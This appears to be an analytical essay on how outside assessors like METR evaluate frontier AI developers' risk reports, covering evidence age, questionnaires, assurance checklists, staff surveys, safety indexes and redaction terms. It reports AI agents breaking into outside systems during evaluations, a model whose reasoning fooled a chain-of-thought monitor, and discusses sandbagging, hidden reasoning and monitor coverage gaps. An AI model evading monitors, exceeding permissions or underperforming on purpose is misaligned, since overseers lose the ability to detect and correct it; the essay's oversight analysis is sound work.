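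An assessment triggered by a model's release also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the dates support the argument, since OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

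Thresholds have become harder to apply as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the coverage date of the report that applied it. Under the new wording, a steady overall pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company said the threshold had been difficult to put into practice, which is plausible. Still, thezvi expects developers to reword a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. An assessor can guard against this by giving a verdict under both the old and new wording.

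The same threshold helps determine when Anthropic must get an outside review. Its policy requires one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic regularly briefs on its risk reports, requests it. Otherwise, the policy requires one only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public report omits information important for judging the risk. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, so whether Anthropic had to get a review depended on a question on which it and METR disagreed. METR reviewed the report anyway, but a less willing company could have avoided a review by concluding that its models had not crossed the threshold, unless the Trust requested one.

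Incidents can produce evidence quickly. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period it studied. An incident at one company can also prompt a search at another. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By the time of the letter, the earliest break-in Anthropic had found was from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. It would make sense for assessment contracts to treat a serious incident at any frontier developer as a reason to check all of them.

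Evaluators who work inside the company don't have to wait for any of these events. But readers see new findings only when the evaluators publish them, so continuous access does not by itself give readers newer evidence.

### How old the evidence gets

Suppose an assessor sets a coverage date every *T* days and publishes each assessment *L* days after its coverage date. The newest public evidence is *L* days old on publication day and reaches *L* + *T* days old by the time the next assessment appears. Because its age rises steadily, the average is *L* + *T*/2 days.

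With an interval of 180 days and a lag of 30, the evidence is 30 to 210 days old, and 120 on average. This is about the slowest schedule that Anthropic's policy allows for its own reports.

Cutting the lag by one day lowers the average age by one day, while cutting the interval by one day lowers it by only half a day. Publishing 30 days sooner therefore lowers the average age as much as assessing every 120 days instead of every 180, or roughly three times a year instead of twice.

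In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its old set of tasks, and every 89 days on its new set. If the doubling time is *D* days, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*a*/*D*) over *a* days.

| Age of the evidence | Growth if horizons double every 109 days | Growth if they double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (newest) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
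| 120 days (average) | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 210 days (oldest) | 3.8 times | 5.1 times |

METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the gap between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks.

A fourfold longer time horizon does not mean four times the risk. Time horizons usually assume a success rate of 50 percent. At 80 percent they are shorter, although foxphilip points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they also grow exponentially. Neither version measures whether a model would try to do harm or whether the company would stop it. Safeguards can improve while abilities grow, and can fail when abilities have not changed, as the filters on contractors' chats did. An individual developer's abilities also advance in steps, so if its staff have not begun using a new model since the coverage date, the old evidence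 about what its models can do may still be fairly good.

The growth matters most for arguments about what a model cannot do, such as METR's main reason in October for agreeing that the risk was low. By contrast, a rule that two people must approve access to model weights can keep working just as well for years if nobody changes it.

### Coverage dates in practice

Anthropic's report of August 2026 had a coverage date of 15 July and appeared on 14 August, the last day allowed under the 30-day limit. Anthropic had introduced coverage dates only in July, so that its reports could be thorough and stay applicable for several months without staff having to add very recent changes at short notice. A report may include later information, but Anthropic does not promise that this information is complete.

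That is a reasonable way to finish a 186-page document, but a lot happened in those 30 days. Anthropic started searching for break-ins on day 8 and disclosed three on day 15, as it recounted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI reported another incident, involving Mythos 5, on day 20. thezvi said that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

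The break-ins also make "as of 15 July" ambiguous. At least two of them, in January and April, happened before the coverage date, but nobody at Anthropic knew about them until after it. The phrase could mean either what had happened by that day or what the company knew by then. An assessor can prevent this confusion by stating both the end of the period it is judging and the last day on which it considered new evidence about that period.

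Outside reviews arrived much later than the report itself. The lags for METR's assessments so far vary a great deal.

| METR's assessment | Date of the evidence or draft | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| Review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | February and March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | At least 49 days |
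| Review of the August report's misalignment section | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days |
| Review of the August report's section on automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 5 to 35 days |

The first date is approximate. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the pilot report focused largely on evidence up to 20 August, when Anthropic finished the main draft, and that it made some edits afterwards.

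If METR's January estimates still held, time horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 between the coverage date and 5 November. If a reviewer always took 113 days and started a review every 180 days, the newest outside verdict would be 203 days past its coverage date on average and 293 days at worst, by which point horizons would have grown by a factor of 6 to 10. METR's actual schedule for automated research was close to this. Its previous review, METR (2026), came out on 8 May, 181 days before 5 November. On 4 November, METR's newest published review of Anthropic's case about automated research still concerned a report from February.

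METR published the last two assessments in the table on the same day, but one covered July and the other October. For the October assessment, METR had wide access to Anthropic and could study the current situation directly instead of waiting for the company to write about it.

Reviews of written reports could also come out sooner. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, and the company wants to work towards having them finish before its board sees the report. If the review came out with the report, its lag would fall from 113 days to 30, cutting the average age by 83 days without any extra assessments. But the reviewer would have to work from a draft, which the developer might change in response. METR has handled this by publishing separate reviews of the original and updated versions.

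### Making a conclusion last

An assessor can say how it expects the risk to change. METR's Frontier Risk Report warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", so readers could expect the reassuring part of its conclusion to weaken. But the forecast had no date or probability, so it would be hard to judge later whether it was right. A more useful forecast might give the probability that, by 1 September, a model in internal use will pass a particular test of hiding its activity from investigators.

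Anthropic's August report covers misalignment risks only from models that already existed, although it considers how those models could corrupt their successors. thezvi would have liked projections for future models too. Cotra has doubts about predicting this risk even a few months ahead, which is a good reason to forecast only short periods, state how uncertain the forecasts are, and not let an old conclusion stand until somebody happens to replace it.

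A conclusion can instead stay valid for as long as stated conditions hold. METR (2025) noted that in the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that every audit finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The following conditions might apply to the kinds of arguments that assessors have accepted so far.

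| Reason for thinking the risk is low | The conclusion lapses when |
|---|---|
| Models must write out long reasoning, so monitors can read it | Staff begin using a model whose architecture lets it reason at length without writing |
| Models are too weak to hide a large operation | A model in internal use passes an agreed test of stealth, or clearly outperforms every model assessed |
| Monitoring covers the company's agents | Any group of users has worked without monitoring for more than a day |
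| Nobody has found a serious incident | Somebody finds one, whenever it happened |

The developer will usually be the first to know that a condition has failed, so it should have to tell the assessor within a few days. Anthropic's current policy is weaker because it generally lets the company wait until its next risk report to disclose that it has departed from the safeguards described in an earlier one. Once told, the assessor should announce that the conclusion has lapsed and explain that this means only that no independent party currently vouches for it. If everyone treated a lapse as proof of danger, developers would resist setting any conditions strict enough to matter.

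Assessors need to correct conclusions that were wrong from the start as well as withdraw outdated ones. When Anthropic published its February 2026 report, its filters against biological weapons had already been off for contractors for about nine months. A condition based only on later changes would not have caught this. The Next Web reported that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in August.

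Short updates can help between full assessments. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it promised a further review if Anthropic's final public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Similarly, when a company starts using a new model, METR could check the listed conditions and publish a page showing which still hold. Readers would have fresh evidence about those conditions, but the rest of the assessment would still go out of date.

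### Frequency, depth and staff time

Anthropic used to assess its models at least every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because, according to its policy's changelog, the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This explanation is plausible, though a company has an interest in less frequent assessment. If staff with full access to their own models could not keep up with a three-month schedule, an outside assessor would probably find it harder.

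Suppose an assessment takes six people three months. Assessing four developers twice a year would then require 12 full-time staff. Assessing them four times a year would require 24, and each team would have to begin its next assessment as soon as it finished the last one. That would leave METR with few people to develop harder tests.

Much of what changes quickly is also easy to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments of slow-changing things like governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major events, and continuous automated monitoring of things like system settings. A program that sent a harmless test request through every contractor account each morning could have found the missing filters within a day. Two deep assessments a year with checks like this in between would probably be better than four hurried assessments.

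### Joint and staggered rounds

An assessor working with several developers can examine them all at once, as METR did in early 2026, or one after another. A joint round makes it easier to compare companies, because the assessor can run the same tests on models from the same month. It also suits METR's aim of combining assessments of individual developers into a judgement about the whole industry. But the assessor has to do all the work at once, and one slow company can delay publication for everyone. The public's evidence about every company is also at its oldest at the same time, just before the next round.

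If an assessor examines each of four developers every 180 days and staggers the start dates by 45 days, a new report appears every 45 days. With a 30-day lag, readers always have evidence about at least one developer that is no more than 75 days old. They can also learn something about the other developers from it, because leading developers' models tend to have similar abilities and faults.

The drawback is that differences between developers become hard to interpret. The first and last developers in the cycle would have coverage dates 135 days apart, and time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 in that period. The last developer's models might look more dangerous only because the assessor tested them later. The assessor could instead give all four developers the same short set of tests on one date and stagger the slower work on safeguards, staff interviews and internal records.

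Either way, the assessor should publish the timetable in advance. If it listed a developer for March and no report on that developer appeared, readers would at least know to ask why. Readers of METR's pilot could not do this, because the pilot let companies withdraw without being named.

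## Asking questions and checking the answers

An assessor has to ask the developer for facts that tests of a model cannot reveal, such as how many employees use it, which agents run without a monitor and what happened during training. The answers may be vague, mistaken or deliberately false.

### Turning a threat model into questions

A questionnaire can start from a threat model, which is an account of how a particular harm could happen. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the subject into three areas. The first is what incidents reveal about the models' alignment, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. The second is whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without getting caught. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. These areas are too broad to ask a company about directly, so the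 assessor has to pick one way things could go wrong and break it into steps.

Suppose assessors worry that a model could corrupt its successor's training data. For this to happen, the model would have to be able to write subtly harmful data, its agents would need permission to change the real data, and both the monitors and the staff who inspect the data before training would have to miss the change. Assessors can turn each step into a question, such as which agents could change training data last quarter, or what share of the data a person or an independent program inspected.

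The developer's own risk report may already contain the steps. Anthropic built the misalignment section of its August 2026 report around eight claims, some with several parts. One part is that catastrophic harm from internal use is "likely to be mitigated" if the threat is reversible. An assessor could ask which threats count as reversible, how soon staff would have to notice each one, and how long they took to notice in the last drill. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the whole evaluation around trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. But as Cotra pointed out, few such claims are specific enough to test. The assessor may have to write a more specific version and ask whether the developer will stand by it.

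In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a preliminary list for developers. METR wanted companies to share more about how they train their models and what those models can do, including models the public never gets to use. According to Pulse Augur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR recognised two drawbacks. The first is that some answers could help competitors, so METR suggested that developers might give those answers only to governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. The second, which is harder to fix, is that a company that has to report the risks it finds has a reason not to look for them. An assessor can reduce this problem by always asking how the company looked for risks as well as what it found.

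It also helps to ask for a number, a document or a signed statement instead of a description. "We monitor our agents closely" could describe a company that checks 99 percent of their work or one that checks 10 percent. A number leaves less room to mislead, provided the assessor specifies the dates it covers and what counts as a check. Documents are most convincing if staff wrote them for their own purposes before the assessor asked. Signed statements are useful for facts that no document records, for example that nobody on the training team has seen the model fail a test on purpose. Someone who has to sign such a statement will probably check with colleagues first.

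### A sample questionnaire

The questions below are an illustration and do not come from any assessor's actual questionnaire.

| Subject | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How capable is your strongest model? | List every model that any employee used between 1 July and 30 September, with the date of first use and its scores on these five tests. What is the hardest task staff have seen each one complete? |
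| Internal use | Do staff use unreleased models? | How many employees and contractors used each model each week? Which systems could its agents change without a person's approval? |
| Monitoring: coverage | Do you monitor your agents? | What percentage of agents' transcripts did a monitor check in training, in testing and in everyday work? Name every group of users it did not cover, with dates. |
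| Monitoring: quality | Are your monitors effective? | When your testers last tried to get harmful actions past the monitors, how many attempts did they make, and how many did the monitors catch? Attach the ones they missed. |
| Incidents | Have you had any serious incidents? | Attach the record of every case since 1 January in which an agent exceeded its permissions. How did you search for cases, and which transcripts did you not search? |
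| Training: reasoning | Do you avoid teaching models to hide their reasoning? | List each stage of training in which the content of the chain of thought could affect the reward, and the share of training it made up. The head of training should sign the answer. |
| Training: deliberate failure | Does the model ever underperform on purpose? | Provide a signed statement that nobody who trained or tested the model knows of such a case, and describe the monitoring that would have caught one. |

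The request for missed attempts matters because a catch rate treats all failures alike. After the break-ins at outside companies, Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read the chain of thought after the fact would have caught them. They missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was a simulation, but they caught the others. Anthropic considered the Mythos 5 case the most worrying of them. (Its separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.)

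A company may already have the records an assessor needs about incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. An assessor could ask to see any other cases OpenAI had tracked, and ask why it had not published them.

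Precise questions take longer to answer, and some will require an engineer to write a new database query. If the company's goodwill is limited, the assessor should probably send a few precise questions instead of many vague ones. A company can still answer exactly what it was asked and leave out the fact that matters, so the assessor should end with an open question about what else a worried employee would want them to know.

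### Assurance checklists

An assurance checklist lists the assumptions that would undermine an assessor's whole analysis if they were wrong, and the developer confirms or denies each one. METR introduced the method in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in what it had read in the model's chain of thought. The public could not judge how probing the questions were, because the published report omitted their specific wording, as METR's Lucas Sato explained.

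Two months later, METR published the full checklist it had given Anthropic for its review of the pilot sabotage report, though not Anthropic's answers. It contained ten assumptions. METR asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each and to explain briefly. Five of them, in simplified form, were:

- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly reduce its abilities in autonomy or AI research.
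- METR knew about any surprising feature that would make the model substantially more capable, such as a scratchpad that many copies shared.
- The model did not do enough hidden computation between one visible token and the next to reason about something as complex as deceiving its testers.
- There was no known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear or innocent. Anthropic had not rewarded the model for reasoning that people approved of, or penalised it for reasoning about deception.
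- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring that should have detected this was running.

The other five covered whether METR's access was good enough to get the model's best performance and whether Anthropic knew of anything else that would make the tests misleading.

The fifth assumption is well drafted, because a company that had never looked for deliberate underperformance could truthfully say it had seen none, but not that suitable monitoring was running. The catch-all items at the end are weaker, because which information is "essential" is a matter of opinion. They still make it harder for a company to excuse an omission later by saying that nobody asked.

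METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that they could object to anything they knew was wrong. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account was not substantially different.

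A single interview is a weak check. Suppose 30 percent of the relevant staff know that an answer is false, and half of those would say so. Each interview then has a 15 percent chance of exposing the problem. Five interviews would raise the chance to 56 percent and ten to 80 percent, assuming the company did not influence who came forward. Even ten interviews would not expose a lie that only two executives knew about.

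METR found the most important error, in Anthropic's answer about training pressure on the chain of thought, by asking follow-up questions about what the answer was based on. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. Whoever filled in the checklist presumably believed the answer, so a signature alone would not have helped.

When METR published this first attempt at a review, it acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models, even though those estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. The checklist therefore protected METR much better against honest mistakes and carelessness than against fraud.

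Assessors have since relied even more on developers' answers. In September 2026, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about capabilities and control, an interview with one member of an Anthropic team that follows AI research, and what METR knew about earlier models. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. Relying on the developer this way is sensible when time is limited and most available tests have become too easy, but the developer could then mislead the assessor just by leaving out an unusual score.

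### Surveys of the developer's staff

Employees use unreleased models all day, so they are a natural source of information about what the models can do. Anthropic asked sixteen of its employees for its February 2026 risk report, after most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the sixteen believed it could.

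METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence. METR had obtained the questions, which revealed problems that the summary of the results did not. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 and someone who thought it was 2 in 5 would have ticked the same box. Anthropic was trying to establish that the risk was very low, which even a unanimous result could not have shown.

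The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level at stake, and its opening stated that the answers would be a main input in deciding whether to rule that level in or out. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR regarded this as a minor problem, since telling people the purpose of a survey is not improper. But employees know that a higher safety level means more work for their company, and they could see from the table which answer their colleagues expected.

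Five of the sixteen initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. METR more accurately reported that one participant had not answered and fifteen had put the chance below 50 percent, some of them only after the follow-up.

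METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people with worrying answers hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even a polite follow-up biases the results if it goes only to those people. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, and nobody gave them a chance to revise their answers upwards. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by sending all sixteen the same follow-up.

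The sample was also small, which METR again considered a minor issue. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 100 respondents, the limit would be 3 percent. A larger sample would give a better estimate of what employees believe, but those beliefs could still be wrong.

METR doubted the calibration of Anthropic's staff, meaning how well their stated confidence matched the facts, because of its own earlier research. In a randomised trial in 2025, software developers who used AI tools took about 20 percent longer than those who did not, but thought the tools had made them faster. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view in February 2026 that the tools probably did speed developers up more by then, but that its new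 data were very weak evidence of how much. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, making the survey's results conservative. METR was more worried about their estimates of how much better the model might do with improved tools, because employees who had not spent much time with it had little basis for guessing.

METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, recording how long each person had used the model, and letting people answer with options such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or a percentage of their choice. An assessor could go further and run the survey itself, without telling managers who said what. It could also ask employees to predict a few things that will soon be known, such as whether the model will finish a certain project by June, and later give more weight to the survey answers of those who predicted correctly.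 METR also wanted evidence that does not depend on anyone's impressions, including how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on different parts of its research.

### The fourth break-in and other ways to check

Anthropic discovered the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because an outside organization, METR, had asked for raw data. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to search its records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that included the one from January. Staff noticed them only in August, while assembling material for METR.

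Preparing records for METR forced Anthropic to work out which records it had, and would have done so even if METR had read none of them. If METR had asked only for a written account of the incidents, Anthropic's staff could have sent the July findings again.

Rereading a random sample would probably not have been an effective check on this search. The first three incidents involved six runs. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95 percent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. No sample from the list could have included the fourth incident, because its run was missing from it. Sampling works much better for checking claims about common events, such as a claim that monitors checked 95 percent of transcripts. For rare events, the assessor should first check that the list is complete, for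 example by comparing the number of transcripts with the number of runs for which the company's servers recorded computing time. The same comparison might have exposed the missing logs of Anthropic's contractors.

Anthropic's second, much wider search first flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that misses three incidents in ten would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic may also have designed the search with those four in mind. A better test would be for an assessor to hide a few dozen realistic fake incidents in the data and count how many the search finds. The fake incidents would need to match what the company is looking for. In 2025 METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its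 own dataset of agents' misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the monitors were looking for different things.

Raw data can also reveal errors in a developer's interpretation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it no longer trusted this explanation for Mythos 5, after rerunning the model from points midway through the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. An assessor with only the July account would have recorded a configuration error and perhaps missed a problem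 with the model.

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. Interviews are most useful when several people describe the same event separately. The engineer who set up a test, the person who read the alert and the manager who decided what to do will each know something different, and the assessor can compare their accounts with messages written at the time.

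All these checks work better if lying carries a penalty. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it is less clear how this applies to private answers to an assessor. A contract could cover those answers by requiring a named executive to sign them and letting the assessor say publicly if one was false. The penalty should fall on people who knew an answer was false or did not bother to check it, not on a company that corrects its own answers. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had good reason to avoid re-examining its chain-of-thought training, or to keep quiet about the fourth break-in.

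Even accurate answers may not settle the question, because more checking does not remove doubt about how to interpret them. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

### Indexes built on public information

Two well-known indexes compare developers without private access to the companies. Both use what companies publish and anything more they supply when invited, so even a company that refuses to cooperate gets a score.

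The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and disclosures, supplemented by a survey of the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did best on information sharing, where the top grade was B+, and worst on existential safety, where the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ and gave six of the nine an F.

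*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual project led from Stanford University, measures only how much a company discloses about its flagship model, including its training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. It does not judge whether the company is safe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use the models after release. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of scores, around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest.

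| | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices | Public disclosure about a flagship model |
| Companies scored | 9 | 13 |
| Companies that contributed | 5 completed the survey (56%) | 7 submitted a report (54%) |
| If a company did not contribute | Reviewers used public information | The index team wrote the report |
| Best result | C+ | IBM, in a group around 75 out of 100 |
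| Weak results | Three companies failed | The lowest group averaged about 15 |

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the safety survey, and three of the four received an F. An F could mean that a company's practices are poor or that it does safety work it hasn't disclosed. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five of eight companies took part in the previous edition. Five also took part this time, but the index had added a ninth company, so the response rate fell from 63 to 56 percent.

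Comparing scores across years requires similar care. The average transparency score was 58 in 2024 and 18 points lower in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* highlights Meta's fall from 60 to 31. But the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The drop in the average therefore reflects these changes as well as any real decline.

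A company that answers an assessor's questions privately may not be as open with the public. Only weeks after Anthropic answered METR's confidential checklist, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) listed it among the six companies whose reports the index team had to write. Customers may have more influence on what companies publish. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four developers selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models.

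Neither index can detect problems that a company has not noticed itself. When Anthropic came first in the safety index in early July 2026, nobody at the company yet knew about the break-ins of January and April. But the indexes do cover xAI and DeepSeek, which took no part in METR's pilot. An assessor with access to a company can also use the indexes to write its questionnaire, asking directly about any indicator for which the reviewers found no public evidence.

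## Negotiating redactions and publishing the findings

The developer usually reads the assessor's draft report before the public does, and the contract determines what the developer may change. The two sides should agree on these terms before work begins, because a developer that has already seen an unwelcome finding has a reason to define "confidential" as broadly as it can.

### What the developer may change

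The table runs from the strongest right to the weakest.

| Developer's right | What the developer could do | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over publication | Keep the whole report secret | METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's case on misalignment |
| Redaction of any text | Remove the assessor's opinions as well as company secrets | The same review |
| Redaction of non-public facts | Remove evidence but leave the conclusions | METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic |
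| Notice without approval | Read the report early, point out errors and prepare a reply | No known example with a frontier developer |

Anthropic could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and redact any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording and clarity, and kept all its conclusions. METR expects the terms to be different in future.

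Anthropic used its power sparingly on that occasion. A veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers do not see blocked reviews and may never learn they existed. Reviewers may also leave out a harsh sentence if they fear the company would block the whole review over it.

A right to redact any text would let a company delete "we think the monitoring is inadequate", which contains no secret. A right to edit creates a similar problem. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for the model's system card. Anthropic therefore could not publish a summary METR rejected, but readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed. METR could have let readers see the changes by publishing its first draft too, as it did with its May review of Anthropic's case about automated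 research.

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information. This limit is narrower, but it can still cover nearly all the evidence and may cover more than the parties intended. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how fast it was improving its models until METR published an estimate, so a lawyer might argue that the estimate itself was non-public information. A contract should state that the assessor's conclusions are never confidential, even when they draw on confidential facts.

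If the developer is given notice but no right of approval, it might get ten working days to correct mistakes and write a response, after which the assessor publishes whatever it likes. Anthropic's newer terms with METR come closer to this. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, though it can still require redactions in certain categories. Notice alone suits an assessor who has seen no secrets, such as one working from public documents, but a developer seems very unlikely to accept it from people who have read its training records.

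### METR's approach since October 2026

METR set out its general approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under this approach, a developer may withhold information from the published report if METR can disclose that information was withheld and describe the effect on its findings. METR does not call this an assurance of safety. The terms only help readers see where evidence is missing, so a company could accept them in full while running dangerous models.

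The terms also set no minimum for how much evidence must be made public. They rule out a report that looks complete when it isn't, but a developer could redact every page of evidence and still comply, as long as METR could say that it had done so.

METR had followed a similar practice informally for at least a year. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR stated that OpenAI's redactions had not affected its conclusions. When readers asked about the redactions online, Sato listed the missing material: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. A list like this takes a few minutes to write and reveals almost none of the redacted information.

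However, the statement "the redactions did not affect our conclusions" can reassure readers more than it should. An assessor reaches its conclusions from the unredacted material, so removing text afterwards will rarely change them. Readers need to know whether they could reach the same conclusions from the text that remains. In the GPT-5 case, they could not judge whether METR's confidence in OpenAI's checklist answers was justified. METR's later wording is better because it covers whether a finding depends on redacted information.

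### Testing a request to withhold something

Anthropic gives two grounds for withholding safety information, misuse and commercial sensitivity. Developers can also have good reasons to protect their security and people's privacy. For each kind of redaction request, an assessor can ask a question that the developer should be able to answer.

| Ground | What a developer might withhold | Question to ask | What the assessor can usually still publish |
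|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A gap in the monitoring of its agents | Could an attacker use this today? | That there was a gap and how long it lasted, with details once staff have closed it |
| Misuse | A prompt that defeats safeguards against biological weapons | What could a malicious reader do that they could not do before? | How often such prompts worked |
| Trade secrets | A training method | What would a competitor's engineers do differently after reading this? | How much the method helped, without how it works |
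| Privacy | An employee's interview or a user's chat | Could a colleague or friend recognise this person without the name? | A paraphrase, or the number of people who gave the same account |

Embarrassment and harm to the share price are not valid grounds for redaction. A developer will seldom give either as its reason, so the assessor has to check whether the stated ground fits the passage.

METR's most detailed public check of redactions was in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on what kinds of information were missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against society's, and whether they were relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic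 filtered training data and trained its models, how its models differed between generations, and the state of some internal research. METR found them justified on balance.

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers know that the rest of the text is complete.

METR did ask for one improvement. Anthropic had removed the evidence it used to rule out a dramatic difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. METR's own view of Opus 4 relied partly on that evidence, and it recommended that Anthropic include a summary. In the final version, Anthropic said it had given METR an estimate of how much effective compute had grown, but did not state the estimate. Readers still could not check the number, but they knew what kind of evidence it was and that an outsider had seen it.

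The fourth question was too narrow because it asked only about disagreements. A redaction can matter just as much when the assessor agrees with the developer, since that is when readers are most likely to feel reassured by evidence they have not seen. METR went beyond the question and identified the redactions that were material to its assessment of any claim.

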